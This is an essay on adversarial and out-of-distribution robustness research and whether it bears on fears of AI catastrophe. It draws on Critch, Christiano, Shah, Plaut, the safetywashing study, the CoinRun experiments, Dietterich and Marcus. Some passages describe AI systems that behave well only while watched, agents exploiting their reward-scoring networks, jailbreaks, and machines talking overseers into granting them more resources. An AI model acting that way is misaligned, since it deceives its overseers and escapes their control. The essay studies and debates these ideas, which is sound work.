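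In their 2022 account, Hendrycks and the co-author also reported, without endorsing it, a common argument that human-level AI is a long way off because nobody can rely on AI for important work until it is robust, and robustness improves slowly. Robustness researchers see that slow progress firsthand. To someone who regularly makes classifiers mislabel simple images, a machine capable of overpowering humanity may seem remote. This would partly explain why these researchers aren't more frightened of the models they study.

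But the argument has proved to be a poor forecast. Since 2021 the best CIFAR-10 score has risen by less than nine points, yet companies did not wait for robustness, and general-purpose models have become far more capable and more widely used.

### Two complaints from inside the field

Some robustness researchers had complained about these habits long before Carlini's talk. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, examined well over fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The group concluded that such papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

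Gilmer and colleagues took the scenarios that researchers used to justify the work and asked what a real attacker would do. The most popular scenario was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. An attacker could reliably get that result without any knowledge of machine learning by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, and wind also knocks signs down. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches do try to fool software that looks for copyrighted video, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers create their images from scratch. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could see, and could not find one.

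They also pointed out that the easiest attack is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they increase the number of mistakes on unaltered images. In figures that Bunzel collected eight years later, the leading defended classifier on CIFAR-10 gets about one unaltered image in 16 wrong, compared with one in 200 for the best undefended classifier.

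According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors intended the limit on pixel changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would also solve harder problems. Instead, the best solutions came from training directly on the score, and the benefit did not carry over. To illustrate this, Gilmer's group took the leading defended classifier for handwritten digits, built by Mądry's team, and changed only the background around each digit. The digits remained legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

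The group did not agree on everything. In a passage under his own name, Goodfellow argued that ordinary test images do not realistically represent how people use a classifier either, and that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more for security. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security. This is a fair defence of the research, but not of the papers that presented it as protection for self-driving cars.

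Seven years later Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blamed the slow progress on "misaligned research objectives". They thought researchers had concentrated on improving benchmark numbers and paid too little attention to whether the numbers were right. Later work had broken more than 50 defences published at leading conferences, often with attacks that already existed when the defences appeared.

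Schwinn and colleagues feared a repeat with language models, where mistakes are harder to catch. People disagree about which answers count as harmful, and automated attacks are weaker than skilled humans, so a defence can pass the tests and still fail in use. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to reproduce. Checking a defence takes far more resources than it did with small image classifiers, and they expected fewer outsiders to do it.

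They proposed to address score-chasing with better scoring, based on narrow tasks with clear answers, such as whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs or reveal a hidden key. They also wanted researchers to work on openly available models and set up public rankings like RobustBench. But they acknowledged that simple tasks may drift away from real threats. Defences that did well against small pixel changes had failed against altered colours and bad weather.

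Gilmer's group had asked for nearly the opposite. They wanted researchers to start from real attackers, even if that made the problems messier. Neither group complained that the field ignored catastrophe. A student who followed Gilmer's advice would have studied spam, piracy and harassment, and one who followed Schwinn's would have more trustworthy numbers. Both would probably do better research, but neither would have more reason to think about extinction.

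### An enemy who is a person

The incentive argument applies to almost everybody in machine learning. People who work on translation or speech recognition also chase scores, depend on their advisers' grants and publish small gains. Hendrycks counted the papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, in 2021 and judged that about 2% had anything to do with safety, even with robustness included. If benchmarks make researchers indifferent to catastrophe, they do so across the field, so they can't explain why robustness researchers would be less concerned than translation researchers. No survey has compared the two groups, so there may be no difference to explain. The incentives better explain why robustness researchers, whose subject sounds so close to catastrophic risk, seem to worry no more than others in the field, since their daily work is much the same.

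People who work on the same benchmark can also respond differently to concern about AI catastrophe. One of RobustBench's rankings uses photographs degraded by effects such as blur and snow, a test that Hendrycks designed with Thomas Dietterich. Hendrycks went on to run the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction, while Dietterich refused even to take the AI Impacts survey.

Unlike translation, adversarial robustness is connected with security, and the attacker in its threat models is always a person. In the formula from Mądry's team, the attacker chooses $\delta$ and the trainer chooses $\theta$, while the classifier chooses nothing and needs protecting. People who fear an AI catastrophe imagine the model itself as the attacker, with aims that conflict with its makers'. A researcher can become very good at imagining attackers without ever imagining the model as one. In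 the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) listed general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks as reasons for studying the subject, but not the possibility that a model could have aims of its own.

A background in security might explain the outlook of someone like Carlini or Biggio, but it is a weaker explanation for the many people who came from computer vision and learned to say "attack" along the way. Gilmer and colleagues noted that work on small image changes had developed mostly without close ties to older security research on spam and malware. Image researchers adopted the idea of an attacker but not the habit of studying real ones.

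Training in security can also make people more worried about AI. Carlini told the Alignment Workshop that imagining an adversary is a good way to estimate the true worst case. If someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by chance. By the same reasoning, ten years of failing to stop human attackers is a reason to worry about what models might do unprompted. But Carlini's argument covers only accidents. A model that deceived people on purpose would itself be an adversary, and perhaps a better-informed one than any human outsider.

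On the other hand, people in security tend to ask whether anyone is carrying out an attack, and for a long time almost nobody was. According to the blogger Vaudano's notes on another of Carlini's lectures, one slide said that despite several thousand papers "there are basically no attacks". Carlini reportedly added that the subject had been mostly an academic concern for years, but that people now needed to worry about it. Researchers who spent a decade warning of a danger that was slow to appear might be wary of warnings about a larger one, though this is a guess that a survey could test.

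OOD research offers a rough check on this idea. It relies on the same kind of benchmarks, conferences and grants as adversarial robustness research, but usually involves no attacker. If thinking about human attackers were the main thing that kept researchers from considering AI catastrophe, OOD researchers should be noticeably more worried about it than their colleagues who study adversarial examples.

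## Out-of-distribution research and the dispute over its relevance to catastrophe

Out-of-distribution (OOD) researchers mostly study accidents. For example, a self-driving car trained on data from California may make mistakes in snow, or a hospital's model may start making mistakes after the hospital buys a new scanner. People who fear an AI catastrophe have argued publicly about whether OOD research would help prevent one, and their arguments give some idea of how likely the work is to make a researcher share that fear.

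### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Some OOD researchers build detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data so that a person can check them. A detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags those that score below some threshold. The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence as the score. If a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs gives a new picture a 97% probability of being a dog and 3% of being a cat, the score is the larger number, 97%. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this method in 2016 as a baseline for others to beat.

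Researchers usually compare detectors by mixing test images from the classifier's own dataset with images from a different one. They often report $P(s(x_{\text{in}})>s(x_{\text{out}}))$, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image $x_{\text{in}}$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen unfamiliar image $x_{\text{out}}$. This probability is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for one that guesses.

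*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a popular family of detectors, those based on a classifier's confidence, measures uncertainty instead of unfamiliarity. A blurred photograph of a pet may leave a cat-and-dog classifier undecided, even if its training data included plenty of blurred pets. A fox may look so much like a dog that the classifier is 97% sure it is one. The detector would then flag the pet as out-of-distribution and miss the fox.

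Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes from each picture. Li and colleagues object that distance isn't the same as unfamiliarity either, since an odd-looking dog may be far from the other dogs. They found that larger models, more data, combinations of the two methods and training on sample outliers all failed to remove the problem. If they are right, researchers could keep raising detection scores for years without getting a detector that reliably recognises something new.

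### Keeping accuracy when conditions change

Other OOD researchers try to build models that stay accurate on unfamiliar data. One of their standard datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A team might train a classifier on the photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on the sketches.

The ordinary way to train a classifier is to pool all the training images and minimise the average loss, as in the formula from Mądry's team but without the attacker. Researchers had spent a decade devising alternatives, several of which push the classifier to represent pictures in the same way whatever their style, in the hope that what photographs, paintings and cartoons have in common will also hold for sketches.

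*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared eight such methods with ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote it, worried about how earlier researchers had chosen settings such as how fast a network learns. Developers normally try several settings and keep whichever works best on spare data resembling the test data. Researchers in this field should have no such data, because the test conditions are supposed to be new. Some papers did not explain how the researchers had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out that they had used the test images.

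To make the comparison fair, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed called DomainBed with seven datasets. They gave every method the same 20 attempts at finding good settings, tried three rules for choosing among the results, and ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 neural networks. Ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods. It also beat the best published results, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS. The comparison with published results is less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier teams and varied the training images by cropping them and changing their colours.

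As with adversarial examples, better testing erased much of the apparent progress. But while ordinary training does little against deliberate pixel changes, on PACS a bigger network and more varied images helped at least as much as ten years of special methods. Companies want bigger networks and more varied data for other reasons too.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave practical reasons for out-of-distribution research. They wrote that self-driving cars struggle in unfamiliar light or weather and that medical systems can work at one hospital but fail at another, and they called such failures "a roadblock to their deployment in critical applications". A researcher with that motive wants AI to work well enough for people to use it more.

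### Critch's low score

Andrew Critch saw that as the problem with the field. In the 2020 post that separated existential safety from AI safety in general, Critch scored ten research areas for readers who wanted to reduce extinction risk. The scores, which Critch called "entirely subjective", included how much an area helps existential safety, how much a researcher worried about extinction could learn from it, and how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, which Critch called neglect.

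| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Learning human preferences | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models reach their answers) | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
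| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

OOD robustness tied for the lowest helpfulness score, partly because Critch expected companies to use progress in the field mostly to put more AI into use more quickly. Critch also thought that people in the field seldom think deeply about society and human values, which makes them "collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies" they help to build. Critch would have rated the field higher if it paid more attention to the institutions around AI systems, and praised Thomas Dietterich for work on robust human organisations.

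The neglect scores rest on the argument that industry has every reason to pay for robustness, because a technology company can't sell a product that stops working when its surroundings change. Critch thought the subject had never been badly neglected in the history of automation and never would be. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was a partial exception. Researchers had given robustness less attention there, though this was changing, partly because AI safety had become popular.

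Critch based the score of 4/10 for educational value on a calculation. Suppose society carries out some risky operation a million times, such as handing a task over to an AI system. If the operations are independent, then to be even 55% sure that none ends in disaster, people must be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because $0.9999994^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.55$. Even if the first thousand go well under controlled conditions, whether the rest will go well as the world changes is an OOD question, and Critch thought that studying the field helps people think about it. But Critch doubted that most OOD researchers saw their subject that way. This is only an impression, but Critch had spent two years writing about which research areas matter for extinction.

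### The replies

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, commented on Critch's post that the low score seemed to depend on an assumption about when companies release products. Critch assumed, in effect, that a company launches once reliability reaches a fixed level, say 6 out of 10. Better OOD research would then bring the launch forward, but the product would be no more reliable at launch. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. For example, a company might launch when its ratings for reliability and speed, each out of 10, add up to 10. With better OOD research, it might launch at 8 for reliability and 2 for speed instead of 6 and 4, and customers would get a slower but more reliable system.

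Critch accepted this description of the assumption and defended it, answering that reliability dominates decisions about real-world technology so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Events since then seem to favour Christiano. Companies have released chatbots to hundreds of millions of people even though the chatbots make up facts and users can trick them into giving forbidden help, so reliability was evidently one consideration among several.

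Christiano also responded to Critch's point about a million operations. Developers can test whether a system has some safe property during training, but they also need to know whether it will last. Christiano said that finding this out is basically what OOD research is for, and that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. For those people, generalising from training to use is a central part of the problem. Critch's reply dealt with release dates and did not address this point.

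Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued for OOD work on Critch's terms. Critch had said that technical researchers help most by working out in advance how to meet the demands that governments and the public will make of AI. Shah expected most of these demands to be vague, such as that AI systems be fair. Engineers would then have to decide which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way, and use OOD methods to ensure it does so everywhere. Shah thought this approach could, within a decade, ensure that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking the systems are human.

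Shah put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. The figure was that low mainly because companies have strong incentives of their own to prevent it, but 10% is still a lot when the outcome is that bad. Critch thought these incentives would mostly take care of robustness and that governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with at least that ranking. A commenter called Nisan expressed doubts about markets more bluntly, though about alignment rather than OOD research. Nisan argued that products could satisfy internal reviewers and avoid lawsuits and still be dangerous enough to end the world.

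### Why robustness might matter for catastrophe

One of several arguments that robustness research bears on catastrophe concerns AI systems that behave well only while somebody is watching. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes it in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Developers presumably wouldn't release a system that had behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterwards, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. In an example Plaut borrows from Bostrom, designers want a machine to make paperclips within the law, but it learns only to make paperclips. It might obey the law only while people supervise it. The end of supervision is then a distribution shift, and a method that preserved good behaviour across it would help prevent loss of control.

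Plaut proposes training AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers, to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a person for help. Plaut acknowledges that an agent with bad aims would probably not ask. The method is therefore intended for use during training, before such aims have formed, with agents designed to be uncertain about their objective so that they have a reason to ask. Plaut also concedes that rogue AI is perhaps the least clearly linked to distribution shift of the eight dangers listed at the start of the agenda, which range from medical errors to bioterrorism.

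In another argument, the AI system is the attacker. Developers may use one neural network to score the behaviour of another, for example by estimating how much people would approve of each action. An agent trained to get high scores will tend to find actions that the scoring network wrongly rates highly, just as an attacker finds pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. In the formula from Mądry's team, the agent would choose $\delta$. A more robust scoring network would be harder to exploit. This argument could give an adversarial robustness researcher a reason to think of a model as an opponent.

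Misuse is a more immediate reason to think this research bears on catastrophe. Companies train chatbots to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and users try to get around the refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. Plaut notes that the refusals protect people only if they withstand such attempts. This argument also covers harms short of extinction, since a biological attack could kill a great many people without threatening the species.

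Hendrycks and a co-author wrote a post explaining to readers worried about extinction why they should care about adversarial robustness and other research areas. Hendrycks later became much more sceptical of such explanations. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) prints lists, compiled by Hendrycks, of arguments for and against several kinds of safety research. The list in favour of adversarial robustness includes the argument about scoring networks. The list against it includes the claims that a superintelligent system would not fall for tiny pixel changes, so the problem will disappear as AI improves, and that misuse is a distraction, because nobody could control such a system, whoever built it. The heading calls the arguments on both sides "dubious".

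### Which benchmarks track general capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace these arguments with a measurement. They were concerned about what they called safetywashing, in which a company trains a bigger model, scores higher on some safety benchmark, and advertises the result as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using a statistical method that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by performance on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which could range from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for opposite ones. For image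 classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the capability score.

The results for robustness varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases | 65.5% |
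| AdvGLUE++ | Language questions with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by an automatic search | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and circulated | −31.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes and refines | −42.8% |

ImageNet-A is the closest of these to OOD research because its photographs are unaltered. Its correlation of 97.9% means that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs almost entirely predicts its score there. This fits the DomainBed results and supports Critch's view that companies will improve this kind of robustness as part of their normal business. General progress did not improve resistance to jailbreaks and pixel changes, where more capable models did slightly worse, so those problems need their own research.

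Ren and colleagues acknowledged, however, that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark important. Robustness to invisible pixel changes has a low correlation, but Gilmer's group could find no real attacker who needed such changes. Jailbreaks have a stronger claim to importance, because general progress doesn't fix them and people use them.

Ren and colleagues did not test detectors of unfamiliar inputs because, they said, the area lacked well-established benchmarks. They noted that researchers in OOD detection commonly use the same classifier when they compare detectors, so no one can raise a score just by using a better classifier. But they warned that researchers tend to abandon such practices once a benchmark becomes popular. Researchers who tested classifiers on corrupted photographs had also started with scores that adjusted for general ability, but later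 teams gradually stopped using them.

The nearest evidence concerns whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the results depend on the measure. Among language models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%. Plaut and colleagues found a similar split when they gave multiple-choice questions to 15 language models. In the more capable chat models, confidence was a better guide to which answers were right, but the confidence percentages were no more accurate. General progress therefore seems to improve only part of the ability to recognise doubtful cases.

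### The coin that moved

Plaut's group also tested directly whether detection methods would catch goal misgeneralisation, the kind of failure that worries people who fear loss of control. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training, then competently pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. The standard demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still jumped gaps and dodged enemies skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

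Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a little variety in training prevented the failure. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. But developers can add the right variety only if they anticipate the relevant change.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried letting the agent ask for help instead, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, which Plaut co-wrote. They trained one agent with the coin always on the right and a second, expert agent with the coin in random places, then ran the first agent through 1,000 levels with the coin moved. At each step, it could hand the decision to the expert if the situation seemed unfamiliar. Five of the methods for judging unfamiliarity used the agent's uncertainty about its next move.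 Two others used a leading anomaly detector, applied either to the game's screen or to the agent's internal representation of it.

All the methods did better than an agent that got no help, but none beat an agent that asked for help at random moments. Agents that relied on uncertainty rarely asked when they passed the coin. They asked most often after they had made that mistake, when they reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there.

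To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs, on the altered levels themselves, to decide when to call the expert. The program given the screen image called in 11.4% of the moments when the coin was visible and never when it was out of sight. The program given only the first agent's internal representation called more often when no coin was in view (13.4%) than when one was (6.1%). It had learned to call near ledges, where a wrong jump might carry the character over the coin. Apparently the agent's representation did not record the coin at all, because running right had always been enough to get the reward in training. A detector that uses only such a representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

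In later experiments that Plaut describes, the expert took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple methods did best. One was to ask when the agent had low confidence in its preferred move, much like the baseline from 2016. The other was to ask with a small fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that OOD researchers have mostly studied larger changes than moving a small yellow object to a new place.

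Even the best methods had only moderate success, and CoinRun is a forgiving test because running to the wall wastes time but harms nothing, so asking for help late still works. If reaching the wrong goal killed the character, asking late would be useless, and Plaut would like someone to test that version. In theoretical work, Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations can end up performing nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is. Good detection would therefore be valuable for the reasons Plaut gives, but the methods OOD researchers have developed, mostly for images, did not provide it in a simple video game.

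### From the work to the worry

Critch, Christiano, Shah, Hendrycks and Plaut all take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, but they disagree about how relevant OOD research is to it. Someone could therefore know the field well and accept all its results without having any particular reason to fear extinction. To see a misclassified sketch as a warning of catastrophe, a researcher also has to believe that future systems will pursue goals of their own, that they will be too capable for people to stop, and that OOD failures will persist despite the general improvements that raise scores on tests like ImageNet-A. OOD benchmarks provide no evidence for the first two beliefs, and the evidence on the third is mixed.

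Out-of-distribution (OOD) research also weakens the idea that robustness researchers don't worry about AI catastrophe because they picture human attackers. OOD researchers have no attacker to distract them, but they study ordinary accidents that harm people such as patients and pedestrians. Their training may still help them follow the argument for catastrophe if they come across it, which is roughly what Critch's 4/10 for educational value implies.

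The CoinRun experiments are the OOD work most clearly relevant to loss of control, and at least two of the researchers behind them were worried about AI catastrophe before they did the work. David Krueger, a co-author of the original paper, had already written *ARCHES* with Critch, and Shah was estimating the risk of an existential failure two years before publishing the replication.

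## Thomas Dietterich and Gary Marcus on why extinction is the wrong worry

Some experts on how AI systems fail think extinction is the wrong thing to fear. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, helped Hendrycks design the test that uses blurred and snowy photographs. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main societies of AI researchers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, doesn't work on robustness benchmarks but has long argued that systems which break down on unfamiliar inputs are a poor route to general intelligence. Both want more effort to make AI safe. Dietterich doubts extinction mainly because he questions whether a machine could escape control, while Marcus doubts that anything could kill everyone.

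### Dietterich on crime, breakdowns and runaway machines

*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) paraphrases an interview in which an analyst at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, asked Dietterich about the social effects of AI. In this account, he saw crime as an important short-term risk. He described malware that mutates as it spreads or imitates a bank's customers, and bots that start rumours to move share prices. He thought such malware was feasible and that the people who released it probably wouldn't care how far the damage went.

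According to the notes, Dietterich did not rule out an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own intelligence, becomes better at improving itself, and so quickly far surpasses people. But he saw no evidence that one was likely, though many writers on AI took it as a premise. One of his reasons was memory. CALO, an assistant program he had worked on that was funded by the US military's research agency in the 2000s, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Several of his colleagues went on to develop Apple's Siri, which he thought clearly posed no danger of runaway improvement. He also saw little economic incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities, because automating tasks that people already do well would bring less profit than automating tasks that machines do better.

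These claims were reasonable in 2014, but they describe the software and market of that time. The incentive has since changed. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, was describing technology companies as locked in an arms race and warning that in the worst case it could end in human extinction.

Dietterich gave the public a simpler version in March 2015, after Elon Musk donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, quoted him saying "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". He had in mind self-driving cars, rescue robots and weapons. He considered it more science fiction than fact that machines would become self-aware and try to exterminate people, and expected the most imminent malicious threats to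 come from people using AI for cyberattacks.

Dietterich still supported safety research. In the same statement he called the attention to AI's risks "long-overdue" and welcomed the money. That year he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on robust and beneficial AI, which asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. He had already advised GiveWell on how grants might draw academics into the subject.

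Dietterich's presidential address to the AAAI, published in 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, separated "known unknowns", the uncertainties a system can reason about, from "unknown unknowns", which its model of the world leaves out. For instance, a program that manages a power grid might allow for uncertain demand but have no way to represent a new kind of sabotage. His short 2018 paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, extended the point to the people around the machine. It argued that where errors could be disastrous, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation, the kind that runs dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Critch praised this work.

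Dietterich's worry about failure therefore doesn't rest on a belief that AI will stay weak. He expects people to hand dangerous jobs to systems that make mistakes, and he wants the systems and their operators to survive the mistakes. One of his research problems in 2014 was how to give a machine a model of its own competence, so that it could act alone on easy decisions and consult a person on hard ones. He told GiveWell that the main difficulty was making sure the machine could tell which decisions were hard, and the agent that ran past the coin ten years later had the same difficulty.

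### Four steps to an intelligence explosion

Dietterich (2015) made his fullest case in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the online magazine Edge. He complained that talk of an intelligence explosion made it sound as if researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that would go off once they had enough of it. He argued that nobody could cause an explosion by accident, because it would take a special kind of system that repeats four steps.

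The system must first be able to carry out experiments. Without them, it could learn only what people already know, except in a few fields such as mathematics where reasoning alone can produce new knowledge. Dietterich thought this step was clearly feasible.

An intelligence explosion would also require an AI system to keep discovering new shortcuts for solving hard problems. For most interesting problems, the known methods need exponentially more computation as the problem grows. A delivery driver can visit 10 towns in about 3.6 million different orders and 20 towns in more than two quintillion, so checking every order soon becomes impractical. Progress comes from finding some structure in the problem that makes most of the checking unnecessary. Dietterich said people might hope that no such shortcuts were left to find, but that few computer scientists would claim this was so.

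In the third step, the system uses those discoveries to design new algorithms and computing devices. He thought this was feasible too. In the fourth, it gives its creations the autonomy and resources to repeat all the steps themselves. He knew of no system that had done this, and said it was the only dangerous step. Most of the creations would fail, as most new software does at first, but after enough rounds "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

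Dietterich's remedy was to limit the resources such a system can give to the things it designs. Some writers had objected that a devious machine could talk people into giving it more. He called that great science fiction and said that limits are easy in practice, since engineers impose them every day when they test new devices. He concluded that people "must not grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand". Someone who feared extinction could agree with that, so the disagreement is largely about how easy the advice is to follow.

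In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, though mathematicians who had been working on it dispute the credit. Dietterich had listed theorem-proving among the problems that need shortcuts, so the result is relevant to his second step. But he also gave mathematics as his example of a field that doesn't need experiments, and a single proof doesn't show that a machine can keep finding shortcuts in other sciences.

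The third step has changed more. In 2015 Dietterich reassured readers that virtually all AI systems did jobs such as logistics and medical diagnosis, which carried no risk of a chain reaction. He could not say the same today, because AI companies use their models to write software and to help develop the next models. The fourth step, in which machines give autonomy to machines they have designed, remains further off. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to a Live Science report of September 2026, but OpenAI had chosen the problem and set the budget.

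Competition makes the limits Dietterich recommended harder to keep. A company that restricts its AI agents more tightly than its rivals do may lose customers, whereas an engineer testing a device in a laboratory loses nothing by restricting it. The people who set the limits may therefore want to give the agents more freedom, even if no AI has deceived them.

Another reply is that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued this in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2016. In their view, the risk comes from deploying a system that pursues an objective more intelligently than the people who specified it, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. The system needn't be conscious or hostile, and it needn't arrive soon or suddenly for the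 problem to deserve work in advance.

Russell and Dafoe were answering another sceptic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, not Dietterich. Etzioni had asked AI experts when superintelligence would arrive. Of those who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which he called beyond the foreseeable horizon, and he concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity. Russell had chosen that answer himself but was still worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about threats, and that nobody would ignore climate change because its worst effects were decades away. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Etzioni replied that he agreed with them on the need for data and on the media's misrepresentation of the subject, but that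 they still disagreed on many details.

Dafoe and Russell's argument works against someone who thinks distant dangers can wait. It has less force against Dietterich, who never said the danger was too far away to consider and who proposed a way to prevent it. But it does show that his four steps cover only one route to disaster. A company could give a bad objective to a very capable system that people, rather than a machine, had designed.

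### Why Dietterich declined the survey

Dietterich was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024, he said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but said the survey focused on how much to worry rather than on careful analysis of each risk and what to do about it.

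His objection to the assumption doesn't apply to the questions behind the 5% median, so someone who doubted that such machines would ever exist could give a lower number. Dietterich's complaint that few respondents had made a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, because the survey didn't ask them to back up their estimates.

Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not in place of other research. Critics also suspected bias because AI Impacts had received money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI one of its main causes. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

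It is useful to know what researchers believe, as she wants, and also to have the detailed estimate of the danger that Dietterich wants and said funders should pay for. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam who regretted taking the survey, similarly complained that its questions did not say how extinction would happen. Dietterich does not appear to have published a longer statement on extinction since then, so it is unclear whether the systems of 2026 have changed his mind.

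### Marcus on brittle machines and human survival

Marcus is best known for his case against deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks. In a 2020 paper, *The Next Decade in AI*, he argued that networks trained on ever more data would remain too brittle to achieve general intelligence, and that developers should combine them with explicit knowledge and reasoning. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that people should stop putting all their attention on large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, because they were not the right route to general or robust intelligence, and that their tendency to produce toxic text was "never going to be solved".

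At the time he treated extinction as a distraction. The title of his interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, summarizes his advice.

In March 2023, Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but his reasons had little to do with extinction. A few weeks later, in his talk *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) warned about unreliable systems and misinformation and called for a global non-profit body to regulate the technology. In June he told the news agency AFP that extinction did not worry him much for the moment because "the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

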